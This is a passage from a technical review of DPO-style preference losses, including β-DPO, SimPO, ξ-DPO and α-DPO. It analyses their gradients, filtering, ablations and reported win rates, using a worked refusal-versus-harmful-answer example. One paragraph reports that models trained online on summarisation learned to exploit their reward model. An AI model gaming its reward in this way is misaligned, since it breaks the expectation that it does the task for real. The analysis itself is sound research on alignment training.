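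| 1 | 10 | 0.027 | 94% | 0.025 |
| −1 | −10 | 0.073 | 81% | 0.059 |
| −3 | −30 | 0.095 | 31% | 0.030 |
| −5 | −50 | 0.099 | 3% | 0.003 |

Dropping pairs with a very high M has little effect on training, because DPO had almost stopped updating on them, but dropping pairs with a very low M removes some of the strongest updates in the batch. A pair at M = −5 would get nearly the maximum weight under DPO, yet the filter keeps it only about 3% of the time.

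The filter protects the model when M is low because the label is wrong. But M can also be low because the policy has got a correctly labelled pair badly wrong, and M alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

In a single-epoch run, the model sees each pair only once, so a pair's M reflects only how training on other pairs has changed the policy. If the filter drops the pair, the model never trains on it. This could be a particular problem for refusals in a dataset made up mostly of helpfulness comparisons. Training on those comparisons may make the policy more likely to comply in general, giving refusal pairs a strongly negative M, and the filter would then treat them like labelling errors. This is a conjecture, since Wu and colleagues do not report which pairs the filter removed.

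Their comparison of filtering strategies does show that removing hard pairs can raise the win rate on HH. They ranked the pairs in each batch by gradient and tried removing the top 20%, the bottom 20%, or 10% from each end. Removing the top 20% worked best. They describe these pairs as having the smallest discrepancies and being especially prone to flipped labels. Under DPO, these are also mostly the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly, so the best strategy was probably the one that removed the hardest pairs.

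A separate test varied the share of each batch that the filter removes. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did best with 30% removed, and the 410-million-parameter model with 50%. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models need stricter filtering. A developer who followed this advice with a small model would discard half of the preference data, starting with the pairs furthest from the average.

### Win rates on HH

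The main experiment tested each part of the method separately. The figures are percentage win rates against the chosen responses in the HH test data, as judged by GPT-4.

| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.19 | 51.51 |
| Dynamic β only | 27.15 | 55.19 |
| Filter only | 29.03 | 53.42 |
| Both | 30.18 | 57.07 |

On the largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, the dynamic β added 3.7 points and the filter added 1.9. On the smallest, the filter added more than the dynamic β. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to capacity: a larger model can learn more from a well-chosen β, while a smaller one needs cleaner data. The middle model, with 1.4 billion parameters, fits this explanation only loosely. The dynamic β alone raised its win rate from 42.78% to 43.51%, and the full method raised it to 48.67%. The paper's claim of improvements "exceeding 10%" refers to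 relative gains; the absolute gain on the largest model was 5.6 points.

The table has no error bars, and another test in the paper suggests considerable noise. Wu and colleagues replaced the moving average M0 with a constant and tested six values on HH. The win rates were 53.35% at M0 = 0, 54.00% at 1, 53.85% at 3, 55.61% at 5, 53.19% at 7 and 56.75% at 10, compared with 57.07% for the moving average. They take this as evidence for the moving average, which needs no manual search. But the results differ by up to 3.6 points between neighbouring settings, in no clear order, and the dynamic β alone gained only 3.7 points.

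With α = 0.6, the formula also gives a negative β at the start of the run with M0 = 10. Every M is zero at the first step, so β = (1 − 6) · 0.1 = −0.5. A negative β reverses the loss and trains the model towards the rejected responses, yet this run had the second-best win rate in the test. Perhaps the code sets a floor on β that the paper leaves out, or the experiment used a much smaller α. If there is a floor, β may have stayed at it for much of the run. In that case, a nearly constant, very small β combined with the filter would have done about as well as the adaptive rule.

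Tests of other DPO variants are a further reason for caution about gains of this size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared variants on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five seeds per method. The best variant led DPO by 4.1 points, but even this lead was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

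The HH win rates also don't measure harmlessness, which is part of the dataset. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 which response was "more helpful" and did not mention harm, so it could prefer a detailed answer to a dangerous request over a refusal. The gain from 51.51% to 57.07% is therefore not evidence that the model became safer. The preference for filtering out hard pairs is based on judgments made with the same prompt.

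Wu and colleagues also added a dynamic β to other preference losses. They highlight a gain of 17.9% for IPO, a loss that uses squared error to pull the gap Δ towards a target of 1/(2β). A lower β sets a wider target gap in IPO, and at Δ = 0 it also gives a larger gradient. Describing a low β as "assertive" is therefore correct for IPO but not for DPO.

### The mixture test and the per-pair version

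If β should match the difficulty of the data, it seems natural to give every pair its own value:

β_i = [1 + α(M_i − M0)] · β0

Wu and colleagues tested this version on mixtures of their low-gap and high-gap data. The table gives win rates in percent for DPO and the batch-level method.

| Share of high-gap pairs | DPO | Batch-level β |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.17 | 57.68 |
| 20% | 50.56 | 56.15 |
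| 30% | 47.95 | 51.25 |
| 40% | 29.15 | 34.92 |

The per-pair version reached 49.18% with 10% high-gap pairs, slightly below DPO, and only 16.82% with 40%. The batch-level method beat DPO at every ratio, but it did not prevent the collapse between 30% and 40%. The filter may also explain part of its advantage, because Wu and colleagues present the test as a comparison between two forms of β-DPO rather than a test of the β rule alone.

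The Beta-DPO paper attributes the failure of per-pair β adjustment to outliers. Extreme values of M produce extreme values of β, which give some pairs disproportionate updates and spread out the distribution of M further. The paper reports this wider distribution after training.

The formula suggests a more specific cause. An individual M varies about eight times as much as the mean of 64 pairs, so β_i is often far from β0. With α = 0.5 and M0 = 1, β_i reaches zero at M = −1 and is negative below that. A pair with a gap of −20 has M = −2 and β_i = −0.05. Its gradient weight is −0.013, compared with +0.088 under DPO, so the update pushes the policy further towards the rejected response. That would stretch the lower end of the distribution. If the policy ranks a safety-relevant pair wrongly, this would train the model towards the harmful answer. A floor on β would prevent the reversal, but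 the pair would still get almost no gradient.

Rho objects that β could also become negative under the batch-level method, but this danger is less serious there if the data are shuffled. With α = 0.5, the batch mean would have to fall more than 2 below M0 for β to become negative, which is eight standard deviations in the earlier example. The objection is stronger when batches are grouped by topic or source.

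The per-pair rule also did worse than plain SimPO when M came from fixed reward models, so the policy's changing margins cannot fully explain its failure. Wu and colleagues took M from two separate reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM, whose scores for a pair stay the same throughout training. They applied the batch-level and per-pair versions of the rule to SimPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. With ArmoRM, plain SimPO scored 53.70%, the batch-level version 54.86% and the per-pair version 49.05%. With PairRM, the figures were 44.70%, 45.65% and 43.84%.

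This counts against the linear rule more than against setting β for each pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets β per pair by checking how the policy's log-ratio would respond to a slightly different β. It uses no batch statistics and reports better results than existing methods on chat benchmarks. *SP^2DPO* (2026) fixes a β for each pair before training and treats a larger β as giving a stronger update, the opposite of Wu and colleagues' interpretation.

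### Results on other models and data

With the policy's own margins, the batch-level method raised DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.98% to 23.56% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 40.44% to 43.38% for the Llama model. SimPO's win rate rose by 2.0 and 1.7 points, respectively.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports mostly smaller gains for β-DPO. In the paper's two main settings, β-DPO's average score was 2.2 and 0.6 points above DPO's, and the SimPO version gained 1.1 and 0.8 points. In another setting, β-DPO improved on DPO by less than one point on each of three measures. All of these comparisons show a gain, which makes it less likely that the original gains were pure chance, but the typical effect is small.

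Rho's experiment points to a much larger effect on summarisation. He trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Reddit posts with human-ranked summaries and tested it on 1,000 held-out pairs. A judge model compared each pair of summaries twice, once in each order, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. Rho's own method, which weights each training pair using a separate reward model, beat DPO by 30.9 to 35.0 points, measured as wins minus losses, but beat β-DPO by only 2.2 to 11.3. Rho reports no direct comparison between β-DPO and DPO, but these margins suggest that β-DPO was far ahead.

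Wu and colleagues' own summarisation test agrees with this. On the same kind of data, β-DPO was the only method they tried whose win rate stayed above 50% at different sampling temperatures, which control how random the generated text is. The filter helped more there than on HH, which they attribute to noisier data. However, Rho tuned settings for β-DPO that DPO does not have, so part of the difference may come from tuning. If noisy labels explain the filter's success on Reddit summaries, it would help less on a carefully checked set of refusal pairs, and it would still remove the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly.

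## SimPO: a length-normalised reward with a fixed target margin

β-DPO changes the coefficient on the log-ratio gap but keeps the gap itself. In the refusal example, the gap reached 30 while the harmful answer was still easy to write, because DPO adds up small changes over 300 tokens and measures them from the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced that measure. Simple Preference Optimization, or SimPO, drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, and subtracts a fixed target margin γ. Of these changes, γ looks like the one that delays saturation, but on the refusal pair the other two matter far more.

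### From the DPO loss to the SimPO loss

Meng and colleagues objected to DPO's use of a reference model for two reasons. Running that model takes memory and time, and the reward doesn't match how the trained model generates text, since generation doesn't use a reference model. After they trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

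Their replacement uses the policy alone:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Without the division by |y|, longer responses would tend to get lower rewards. When the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, training on summed log-probabilities would have to inflate the probability of long text to give the chosen response the higher reward. Meng and colleagues expected this to degrade the model.

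Let m be the difference between the two averages:

m = (1/|y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (1/|y_l|) · log π(y_l | x)

The implicit reward margin is then βm. SimPO puts it into the Bradley-Terry model with γ subtracted, so the probability of the observed label becomes σ(βm − γ) and the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(βm − γ)

Statisticians who apply the Bradley-Terry model to sport call a term like γ the home advantage. Here it gives the rejected response an advantage of γ, which the chosen response must offset with a higher reward.

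The effect on length is a better argument for averaging than Meng and colleagues' other argument, that the average log-probability approximates the quantity that guides generation. This describes beam search fairly well, since beam search keeps several candidate texts and commonly ranks them by this average. But most chat models sample one token at a time and never compute an average over the whole response, and Meng and colleagues used sampling for AlpacaEval 2.

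SimPO's β is not comparable with DPO's because SimPO divides by the response length. Meng and colleagues usually set β between 2.0 and 2.5, at least twenty times DPO's 0.1, but β = 2 puts a coefficient of only 2/300, or about 0.007, on each token of a 300-token response.

### The gradient

The same steps as for DPO give:

∇L = −βσ(γ − βm) · [(1/|y_w|) · ∇log π(y_w | x) − (1/|y_l|) · ∇log π(y_l | x)]

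The gradient weight is βσ(γ − βm). The parameters β and γ affect only this weight, whereas averaging also changes the bracketed term and therefore the direction of the update.

The factor σ(γ − βm) equals 0.5 when m = γ/β. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Meng and colleagues settled on β = 2 and γ = 1.6, which gives m = 0.8. At that point, a typical token of the chosen response is e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one.

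A pair that has just met its target therefore still has half of the maximum weight. The factor falls to 0.05 only at m ≈ 2.3, where the ratio of typical token probabilities is nearly 10. Under this formula, SimPO's push continues well beyond the target, although *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as lasting until the pair reaches the target.

### The refusal pair under SimPO

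At the start, the refusal averages −3.0 per token and the harmful answer −1.0, so m = −2.0. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the factor is σ(1.6 + 4) = 0.9963. If the harmful answer falls to −1.1 and the refusal stays at −3.0, m rises to −1.9 and the factor is σ(5.4) = 0.9955.

The next table adds SimPO's changes to DPO one at a time. The last column shows the factor once the harmful answer has fallen to the refusal's −3.0 per token.

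| Loss | Start | Harmful answer at −1.1 | Harmful answer at −3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.047 | about 10^(−26) |
| Averages, reference kept, β = 2 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.018 |
| Averages, no reference, β = 2, γ = 0 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.5 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1.6 | 0.9963 | 0.9955 | 0.832 |

Averaging, with its new scale for β, prevents the early collapse, raising the factor from 0.047 to 0.450 in the middle column. But as long as the loss measures change from the reference model, the factor falls below 0.5 before the two responses are level. Dropping the reference keeps it at 0.5 or above until they are level. By comparison, γ adds about 2% to the weight in the middle column and makes a large difference only when the pair is no longer misranked.

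One can also think of the reference model as setting a target. Meng and colleagues rewrite the DPO loss as a reference-free loss with a separate margin for each pair:

γ_ref = β · log π_ref(y_w | x) − β · log π_ref(y_l | x)

In the length-averaged version with β = 2, the refusal pair has γ_ref = 2 · (−3.0 + 1.0) = −4. The sigmoid in the loss reaches 0.5 when the refusal's reward is still 4 below that of the harmful answer, because that was the gap under the starting model. Dropping the reference raises this target from −4 to 0, and adding γ raises it to 1.6. α-DPO sets a target for each pair and restores part of the reference term.

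SimPO can safely drop the reference term only because it averages log-probabilities over tokens. If they were summed, the refusal's log-probability would be 240 higher from the start because the refusal is much shorter. With β = 0.1 and no reference, the implicit reward margin would be 24 and the sigmoid factor in the gradient about 4 × 10^(−11), so the model would learn almost nothing from the pair. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern on UltraFeedback when they trained a version of SimPO on summed log-probabilities and then compared the responses by average log-probability. Where the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, the trained model still preferred the rejected one.

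SimPO reduces the weight on pairs that the starting model already ranks well. If m is +2 before training, the factor is σ(1.6 − 4) = 0.083, compared with 0.5 for any loss that measures change from the reference model. SimPO therefore shifts training towards pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly by average log-probability, which helps with what Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction. It also gives more weight to mislabelled pairs when the starting model favours the correct response.

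### How much each token counts

The bracket in the gradient divides each response's contribution by its length. Each refusal token therefore has a coefficient of 2 × 0.996/20, or about 0.1, and each harmful token has 2 × 0.996/300, or about 0.0066, so a refusal token counts 15 times as much as a harmful one. The total coefficient is the same for both responses. DPO instead gives every token in both responses the same coefficient, which lets the longer response dominate the update.

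Huang and colleagues derive the gradient with respect to the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For the token that appears in the response, the coefficient is multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The factor 1 − p is about 0.95 for a typical refusal token and 0.63 for a typical harmful one, so the ratio between their gradients is about 22, compared with 15 for the coefficients alone.

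Suppose every token moved independently and in proportion to its coefficient. Then m would rise from −2.0 to the target of 0.8 mostly because the refusal became more likely. The refusal's average log-probability per token would rise by about 2.6, to −0.4, while the harmful answer's would fall by less than 0.2, to about −1.2. The probability of a typical refusal token would rise from 5% to 69%, but that of a typical harmful token would fall only from 37% to 31%.

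Real tokens share parameters, so this is only a guide to the direction of the effect. But it suggests that a strong weight on a safety-relevant pair may not suppress the harmful text much. Making a refusal likely at the start of a reply may be enough for ordinary requests, but it offers less protection once something has led the model to begin the harmful answer. The balance also depends on the response lengths in the data. If the preferred response is a 200-token explanation and the rejected one is a 40-token harmful instruction, each harmful token counts five times as much as each safe one.

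### Which pairs gain from γ

To isolate the target margin, one can compare the gradient weight at a given implicit reward margin z = βm with and without γ. The ratio is:

σ(γ − z) / σ(−z) = (1 + e^z) / (1 + e^(z − γ))

For a badly misranked pair, z is far below zero, so both exponentials are close to zero and the ratio is close to 1. For a well-separated pair, z is large, so the exponentials dominate and the ratio approaches its upper limit of e^γ, which is about 4.95 when γ = 1.6.

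| Implicit reward margin z | Factor, γ = 0 | Factor, γ = 1.6 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.996 | 1.01 times |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.973 | 1.11 times |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.832 | 1.66 times |
| 1.6 | 0.168 | 0.500 | 2.98 times |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.198 | 4.17 times |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 4.83 times |

The target margin γ raises every weight, but it raises those of misranked pairs only slightly because their factor is already close to its maximum of 1. This reduces the weight of hard pairs relative to easy ones. The pair at −2 has 18.6 times the weight of the pair at 3 without γ, but only 4.9 times with it.

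The change is larger at the batch level. Suppose 10% of the pairs in a batch have z = −2 and the other 90% have z = 3. Without γ, the misranked pairs supply 67% of the total weight. With γ = 1.6, they supply 35%. These shares matter more than the absolute weights because Meng and colleagues trained with Adam, which largely cancels any increase in the size of the gradient. In such a batch, raising γ could reduce a misranked refusal's influence on the model.

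That trade could sometimes be reasonable. If training stops as soon as a refusal is slightly ahead, the ranking may be fragile. γ gives pairs with a reward difference between 0 and 1.6 two or three times the weight they would otherwise get, so a developer who wants the safe response to have a secure lead has a reason to use it. It does not help when the safe response is still far behind.

### Losses that stop or pull back

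SimPO's logistic loss keeps pushing the margin z up even after it passes the target γ, though the push weakens as the margin grows. A hinge loss, max(0, γ − z), pushes with constant strength until the margin reaches the target, then stops. A squared loss, (z − γ)², pushes harder the further the margin is below the target, and pulls it back if it goes past. The table gives the strength of the upward push for all three losses, with the target at 1.6.

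| Implicit reward margin z | Logistic (SimPO) | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.996 | 1 | 11.2 |
| −2 | 0.973 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 0.832 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.198 | 0 | −2.8 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0 | −6.8 |

The hinge loss gives weight only to pairs that have not reached the target, which seems ideal for hard pairs. The squared loss gives even more weight to the worst-ranked pairs, with no upper limit, so a mislabelled pair could dominate a batch.

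The published methods with these shapes measure the margin differently, and for the refusal pair this difference matters more than the shape. SLiC-HF, which Meng and colleagues include among their baselines, applies a hinge to summed log-probabilities without a reference model. The refusal's summed log-probability is 240 higher than the other response's, so the hinge is zero from the first step for any target below 240. The pair would then affect training only through a second term in the loss, which trains directly on the chosen response.

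IPO's squared loss has a target of 5 for the log-ratio gap at β = 0.1. The refusal pair reaches this target when the harmful answer's log-probability has fallen by only 0.017 per token, so a typical harmful token still has a probability of about 36%. If training on other pairs lowered the harmful answer's log-probability further, IPO would push it back up.

Both methods did worse than DPO on the Mistral model in Meng and colleagues' tests, but they differ from DPO in several ways. *ξ-DPO* compares stopping and pulling back more closely, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with a squared loss around a target and with versions of that loss that ignore pairs beyond the target completely or almost completely. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.7% with the plain squared loss, below the 24.0% the model scored before training. It was 57.2% when the loss ignored pairs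 beyond the target completely and 57.5% when a slight pull back remained.

The starting margin was below the target for 95% of the pairs, so the damage probably came from pairs whose margins rose past the target during training. The test covers one model and one dataset, but the difference is too large to dismiss as noise. The version that stopped training on pairs once they reached the target also scored slightly above SimPO's 55.6%, which suggests that a model can do well on this benchmark without the extra training that a logistic loss gives pairs past their target.

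### The 2024 ablations

Meng and colleagues removed parts of SimPO to see which ones mattered, and later added the same parts to DPO. They used two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. For Mistral-Base, they fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves, then trained it on UltraFeedback's existing preference pairs. For Mistral-Instruct, they started from a public chat model, sampled five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

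| Loss | Reference | Averages | Target margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | no | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with γ | yes | no | yes | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| DPO with averages | yes | yes | no | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| SimPO without averages | no | no | yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | no | yes | no | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO | no | yes | yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |

SimPO depends on averaging log-probability over the length of the response. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, both models performed worse than DPO and produced long, repetitive outputs. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for the version without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. SimPO's correlation was close to the value before preference training.

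Setting γ to zero lowered the win rate by 4.7 points on Mistral-Base but only 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct, where the standard deviation of SimPO's win rate was 1.4. The difference may arise because the tuned γ was 1.6 for Mistral-Base but 0.3 for Mistral-Instruct. Since e^0.3 is only 1.35, removing γ hardly changed the weights for Mistral-Instruct.

The effect of the reference model is less clear. On Mistral-Base, length-normalised DPO scored 21.0%. Dropping the reference model lowered the score to 16.8%, and adding γ, which gives the full SimPO, raised it to 21.5%. On Mistral-Instruct, dropping the reference model raised the score from 21.7% to 30.9%. Meng and colleagues attribute the gain from length normalisation in DPO to a strong length bias in the Mistral-Base data, and note that chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths in the Mistral-Instruct data. They suggest that DPO gained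 nothing from γ because the reference model already supplies a margin for each pair.

So the best explanation for SimPO's success differs between two models of the same size and family. The table also contains no safety test. Most of UltraFeedback concerns helpfulness, so a higher win rate in these experiments could come entirely from pairs unlike the refusal example. Dropping the reference preserves the gradient in the refusal calculation, but the Mistral-Base result shows that this doesn't guarantee a better chat model.

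### The γ sweep

Meng and colleagues also trained Mistral-Base with a range of target margins. As γ increased, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in a larger share of held-out pairs, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. Larger values of γ also spread out the reward margins and lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses, and eventually the model's text began to degenerate.

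The reweighting by γ may explain part of this. Pairs with a small positive margin get two or three times as much weight, which should make their ranking more secure and raise accuracy. But the model also keeps training on pairs it has already learned, and separating them further doesn't necessarily improve its answers. The loss depends only on the difference between the two averages, so it can keep falling while both responses become less likely.

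The sweep shows why choosing γ by ranking accuracy is risky for refusals. The model could rank more and more refusals above harmful answers while the refusals themselves became less probable. Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between fitting the preferences and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, but do not investigate it further.

### Tuning β and γ together

A pair reaches its target at a separation of m = γ/β, so γ means little without the corresponding β. The table lists the settings Meng and colleagues used. The last column gives the ratio between the probabilities of typical chosen and rejected tokens at the target.

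| Model | β | γ | γ/β | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, relabelled data | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

The last row has the largest γ but the second-smallest target separation. Its weight also falls the fastest once a pair passes its target, because β sets the rate of that fall.

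*ξ-DPO* identifies this coupling as the main difficulty in tuning SimPO, since changing β alters the effect of a fixed γ. It adds that the right γ depends on the data. When two responses share most of their tokens, only a few positions can contribute to the difference, so a large target is too hard to reach.

The supporting experiment is less clear. It used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the low-gap and high-gap data from the β-DPO experiments. On low-gap data, the win rate was 3.2% at γ = 6, 46.9% at γ = 3 and 49.5% at γ = 1. On high-gap data, it stayed between 30.2% and 31.5%. *ξ-DPO* interprets this as a sign that low-gap data are more sensitive to γ. But β was 2 for the low-gap runs and 10 for the high-gap runs, so the target separation γ/β ranged from 0.5 to 3 on low-gap data and only from 0.1 to 0.6 on high-gap data. A target of 3 requires typical chosen tokens to be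 20 times as probable as rejected ones, so the low win rate at γ = 6 is unsurprising, and no high-gap run had a target close to 3.

The proposed alternative has a single parameter, ξ. It divides the difference between the two averages by the size of their sum:

ratio = m / |(1/|y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) + (1/|y_l|) · log π(y_l | x)|

Multiplying both rewards by β does not change this ratio, so β drops out. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1. The loss is the squared shortfall from ξ, and it has almost no effect on pairs whose ratio exceeds ξ. For the refusal pair, the ratio starts at −2/4 = −0.5, so with ξ = 0.35, the value used for the Llama 3 model above, the shortfall is 0.85. When the harmful answer's log-probability has fallen to −1.1 per token, the shortfall is still 0.81, and the gradient weight has dropped by only about 7%.

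*ξ-DPO* computes the starting model's ratio for each training pair and sets ξ at the 95th percentile of these ratios if a strong reward model labelled the data, or at the 99.9th if a weaker one did. This keeps nearly every pair active at the start. On four models, its length-corrected win rate was 1.9 to 3.3 points above SimPO's.

The rule is not entirely free of trial and error, because the two recommended percentiles were the best of the few values tested on the same benchmark, although the alternatives scored only about a point lower. A percentile taken from a mixed dataset could also suit refusals poorly. If most pairs concern style and helpfulness, the shared ξ will reflect how the model separates those pairs, regardless of how large a margin a developer wants for safe responses.

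### Training without a reference

A reference model also limits how far training can change a policy. SimPO doesn't use one, but Meng and colleagues measured only a modest KL divergence after SimPO training. They attribute this to small learning rates, varied preference data and the general ability of language models to learn without forgetting.

SimPO has no reference model, so it relies largely on a low learning rate to preserve the model's existing abilities. Meng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model with SimPO at several rates. At 5 × 10^(−7), the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 26.0% to 44.6%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 78.5% to 77.0%. At twice that rate, the win rate reached 53.7%, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 57.4%. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model showed no such loss. In a separate comparison, DPO also reduced the Llama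 model's mathematics scores, so keeping a reference model does not reliably prevent the loss.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, offer a theoretical basis for dropping the reference. They start from an objective that rewards high scores plus entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are:

maximise E[r(x, y)] + α · H[π(y | x)]

The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/α), which gives r = α log π + α log Z. As in DPO, the Z terms cancel between two responses to the same prompt, leaving σ(α log π(y_w | x) − α log π(y_l | x)). This is a reference-free preference loss on summed log-probabilities. Çağatan and Akgün say that averaging and γ are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation. The theory therefore supports the loss without averaging or γ, which would ignore the refusal pair and did worse than DPO in the 2024 ablations.

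They then tested the entropy objective in online training, where a model generates new text and a reward model scores it. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10^(−6), all three soon learned to exploit the reward model, whatever the strength of the entropy term. At a tenth of that rate, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models trained stably, but the 1-billion model did about as well without the entropy term. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still did not improve on its starting point. Training at the higher rate was stable with a KL penalty towards a reference model.

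Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO avoids this instability because a fixed dataset limits what the model can learn and the target margin, γ, adds some regularisation. The fixed dataset is the more convincing reason, since the model cannot search for new text that fools a reward model. The regularisation claim is harder to support because γ changes the gradient so that the model trains for longer on pairs it already ranks correctly, and Meng and colleagues saw degeneration at large values of γ. The online experiments used one random seed per setting and covered only summarisation. Çağatan and Akgün also tried Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data but could not get a working DPO baseline, so the comparison does not cover refusals.

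Huang and colleagues compared DPO and SimPO offline by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model on 3,000 preference pairs and testing it on 22,267 factual questions. Accuracy fell from 47.8% to 47.1% with DPO and to 45.4% with SimPO at γ = 1.0. The number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose from 1,615 to 1,641 with DPO and to 1,687 with SimPO. Huang and colleagues attribute SimPO's larger decline to the missing reference model and to a target margin that keeps separating responses whether or not the model has learned the facts.

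That explanation fits the loss of accuracy better than the rise in confident errors, which is small for both methods. Huang and colleagues attribute overconfidence to a widening gap in score between the top two candidates for the first token. But that gap widened less with SimPO, from 3.61 to 3.80, than with DPO, where it reached 3.92.

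## Targets and weights set separately for each pair

SimPO gives every pair the same γ, and β-DPO gives every pair in a batch the same β. Several later methods choose a number for each pair instead. The number can enter the loss in three places:

L = −w · log σ(kβΔ − δ)

Plain DPO has w = 1, k = 1 and δ = 0. The gradient weight on the pair is wkβσ(δ − kβΔ), so w, k and δ affect saturation differently.

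### An offset, an inner multiplier and an outer weight

The offset δ moves the point where the update fades. The inner multiplier k gives the pair its own β. The outer weight w scales the pair's update by the same factor at every log-ratio gap. The table shows the gradient weight at four values of the gap for each change applied to DPO with β = 0.1.

| Change to DPO | Δ = −30 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 30 | Δ = 60 |
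|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0953 | 0.0500 | 0.0047 | 0.0002 |
| Offset δ = 2 | 0.0993 | 0.0881 | 0.0269 | 0.0018 |
| Inner multiplier k = 0.5 | 0.0409 | 0.0250 | 0.0091 | 0.0024 |
| Inner multiplier k = 2 | 0.1995 | 0.1000 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |
| Outer weight w = 2 | 0.1905 | 0.1000 | 0.0095 | 0.0005 |

At a gap of 30, the offset raises the refusal pair's weight nearly sixfold, while doubling the outer weight only doubles it. The outer weight would have to be about 10 at a gap of 30, and about 200 at a gap of 60, to keep the pair at its starting weight. On pairs with a large gap, an offset of 2 has almost the same effect as an outer weight of e², or 7.4, but it barely changes the weight on misranked pairs. Only the inner multiplier changes how quickly the update shrinks as the gap grows.

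He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, prove that an outer weight cannot imitate a per-pair β. To match a pair with its own β_i, a loss with a shared β would need the outer weight

w = β_i σ(−β_i Δ) / [β σ(−βΔ)]

The required weight depends on Δ, which changes during training. For β_i = 0.05 and a shared β of 0.1, it is 0.5 at the start, 1.9 when Δ is 30 and 9.6 when Δ is 60. In a one-epoch run, each pair is used only once, so a single weight would reproduce its update, but choosing that weight in advance would require knowing what Δ would be.

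Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed DPO with an offset in 2024, and α-DPO applies the same operation to SimPO's loss. SP²DPO changes the inner multiplier. Rho's Margin Adaptive DPO (MADPO) multiplies each pair's whole loss by a weight, although Rho describes it as creating an "effective target margin", which sounds like an offset.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with an offset | −log σ(βΔ − δ_i) | Offset |
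| α-DPO | −log σ(βm − γ_i) | Offset |
| β-DPO | −log σ(β_batch Δ) | Inner multiplier, shared by a batch |
| SP²DPO | −log σ(β_i Δ) | Inner multiplier |
| MADPO | −w_i log σ(βΔ) | Outer weight |

### α-DPO: a target that moves with the pair

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *AlphaDPO* that SimPO's fixed γ ignores differences between pairs. They interpret SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model U, which gives every token the same probability. The reference term in the DPO loss then becomes β[log U(y_w | x) − log U(y_l | x)], which they identify with γ.

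The identification does not hold, because the term depends on the lengths of the two responses. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a response of length |y| has log U = −|y| · log V. For the refusal pair, with 20 tokens against 300 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the term is about 322 at β = 0.1. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length, as SimPO does, makes both equal to −log V, so the term is zero. A uniform reference therefore gives SimPO with γ = 0, and a positive γ has to be added separately. In the proof, the term is constant because chosen and rejected responses are taken to come from distinct subsets of the vocabulary, but real responses draw on the same tokens.

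The method itself does not depend on this step. Wu and colleagues replace the uniform reference with one that also reflects how far the policy has moved:

π̂_ref(y | x) ∝ U(y | x) · [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^α

Putting this into the DPO loss adds αM to the target, where M = βΔ is DPO's implicit reward margin. Wu and colleagues then standardise M by subtracting its mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives M*. The final loss uses SimPO's averaged log-probabilities:

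L = −log σ(βm − sg[γ + αM*])

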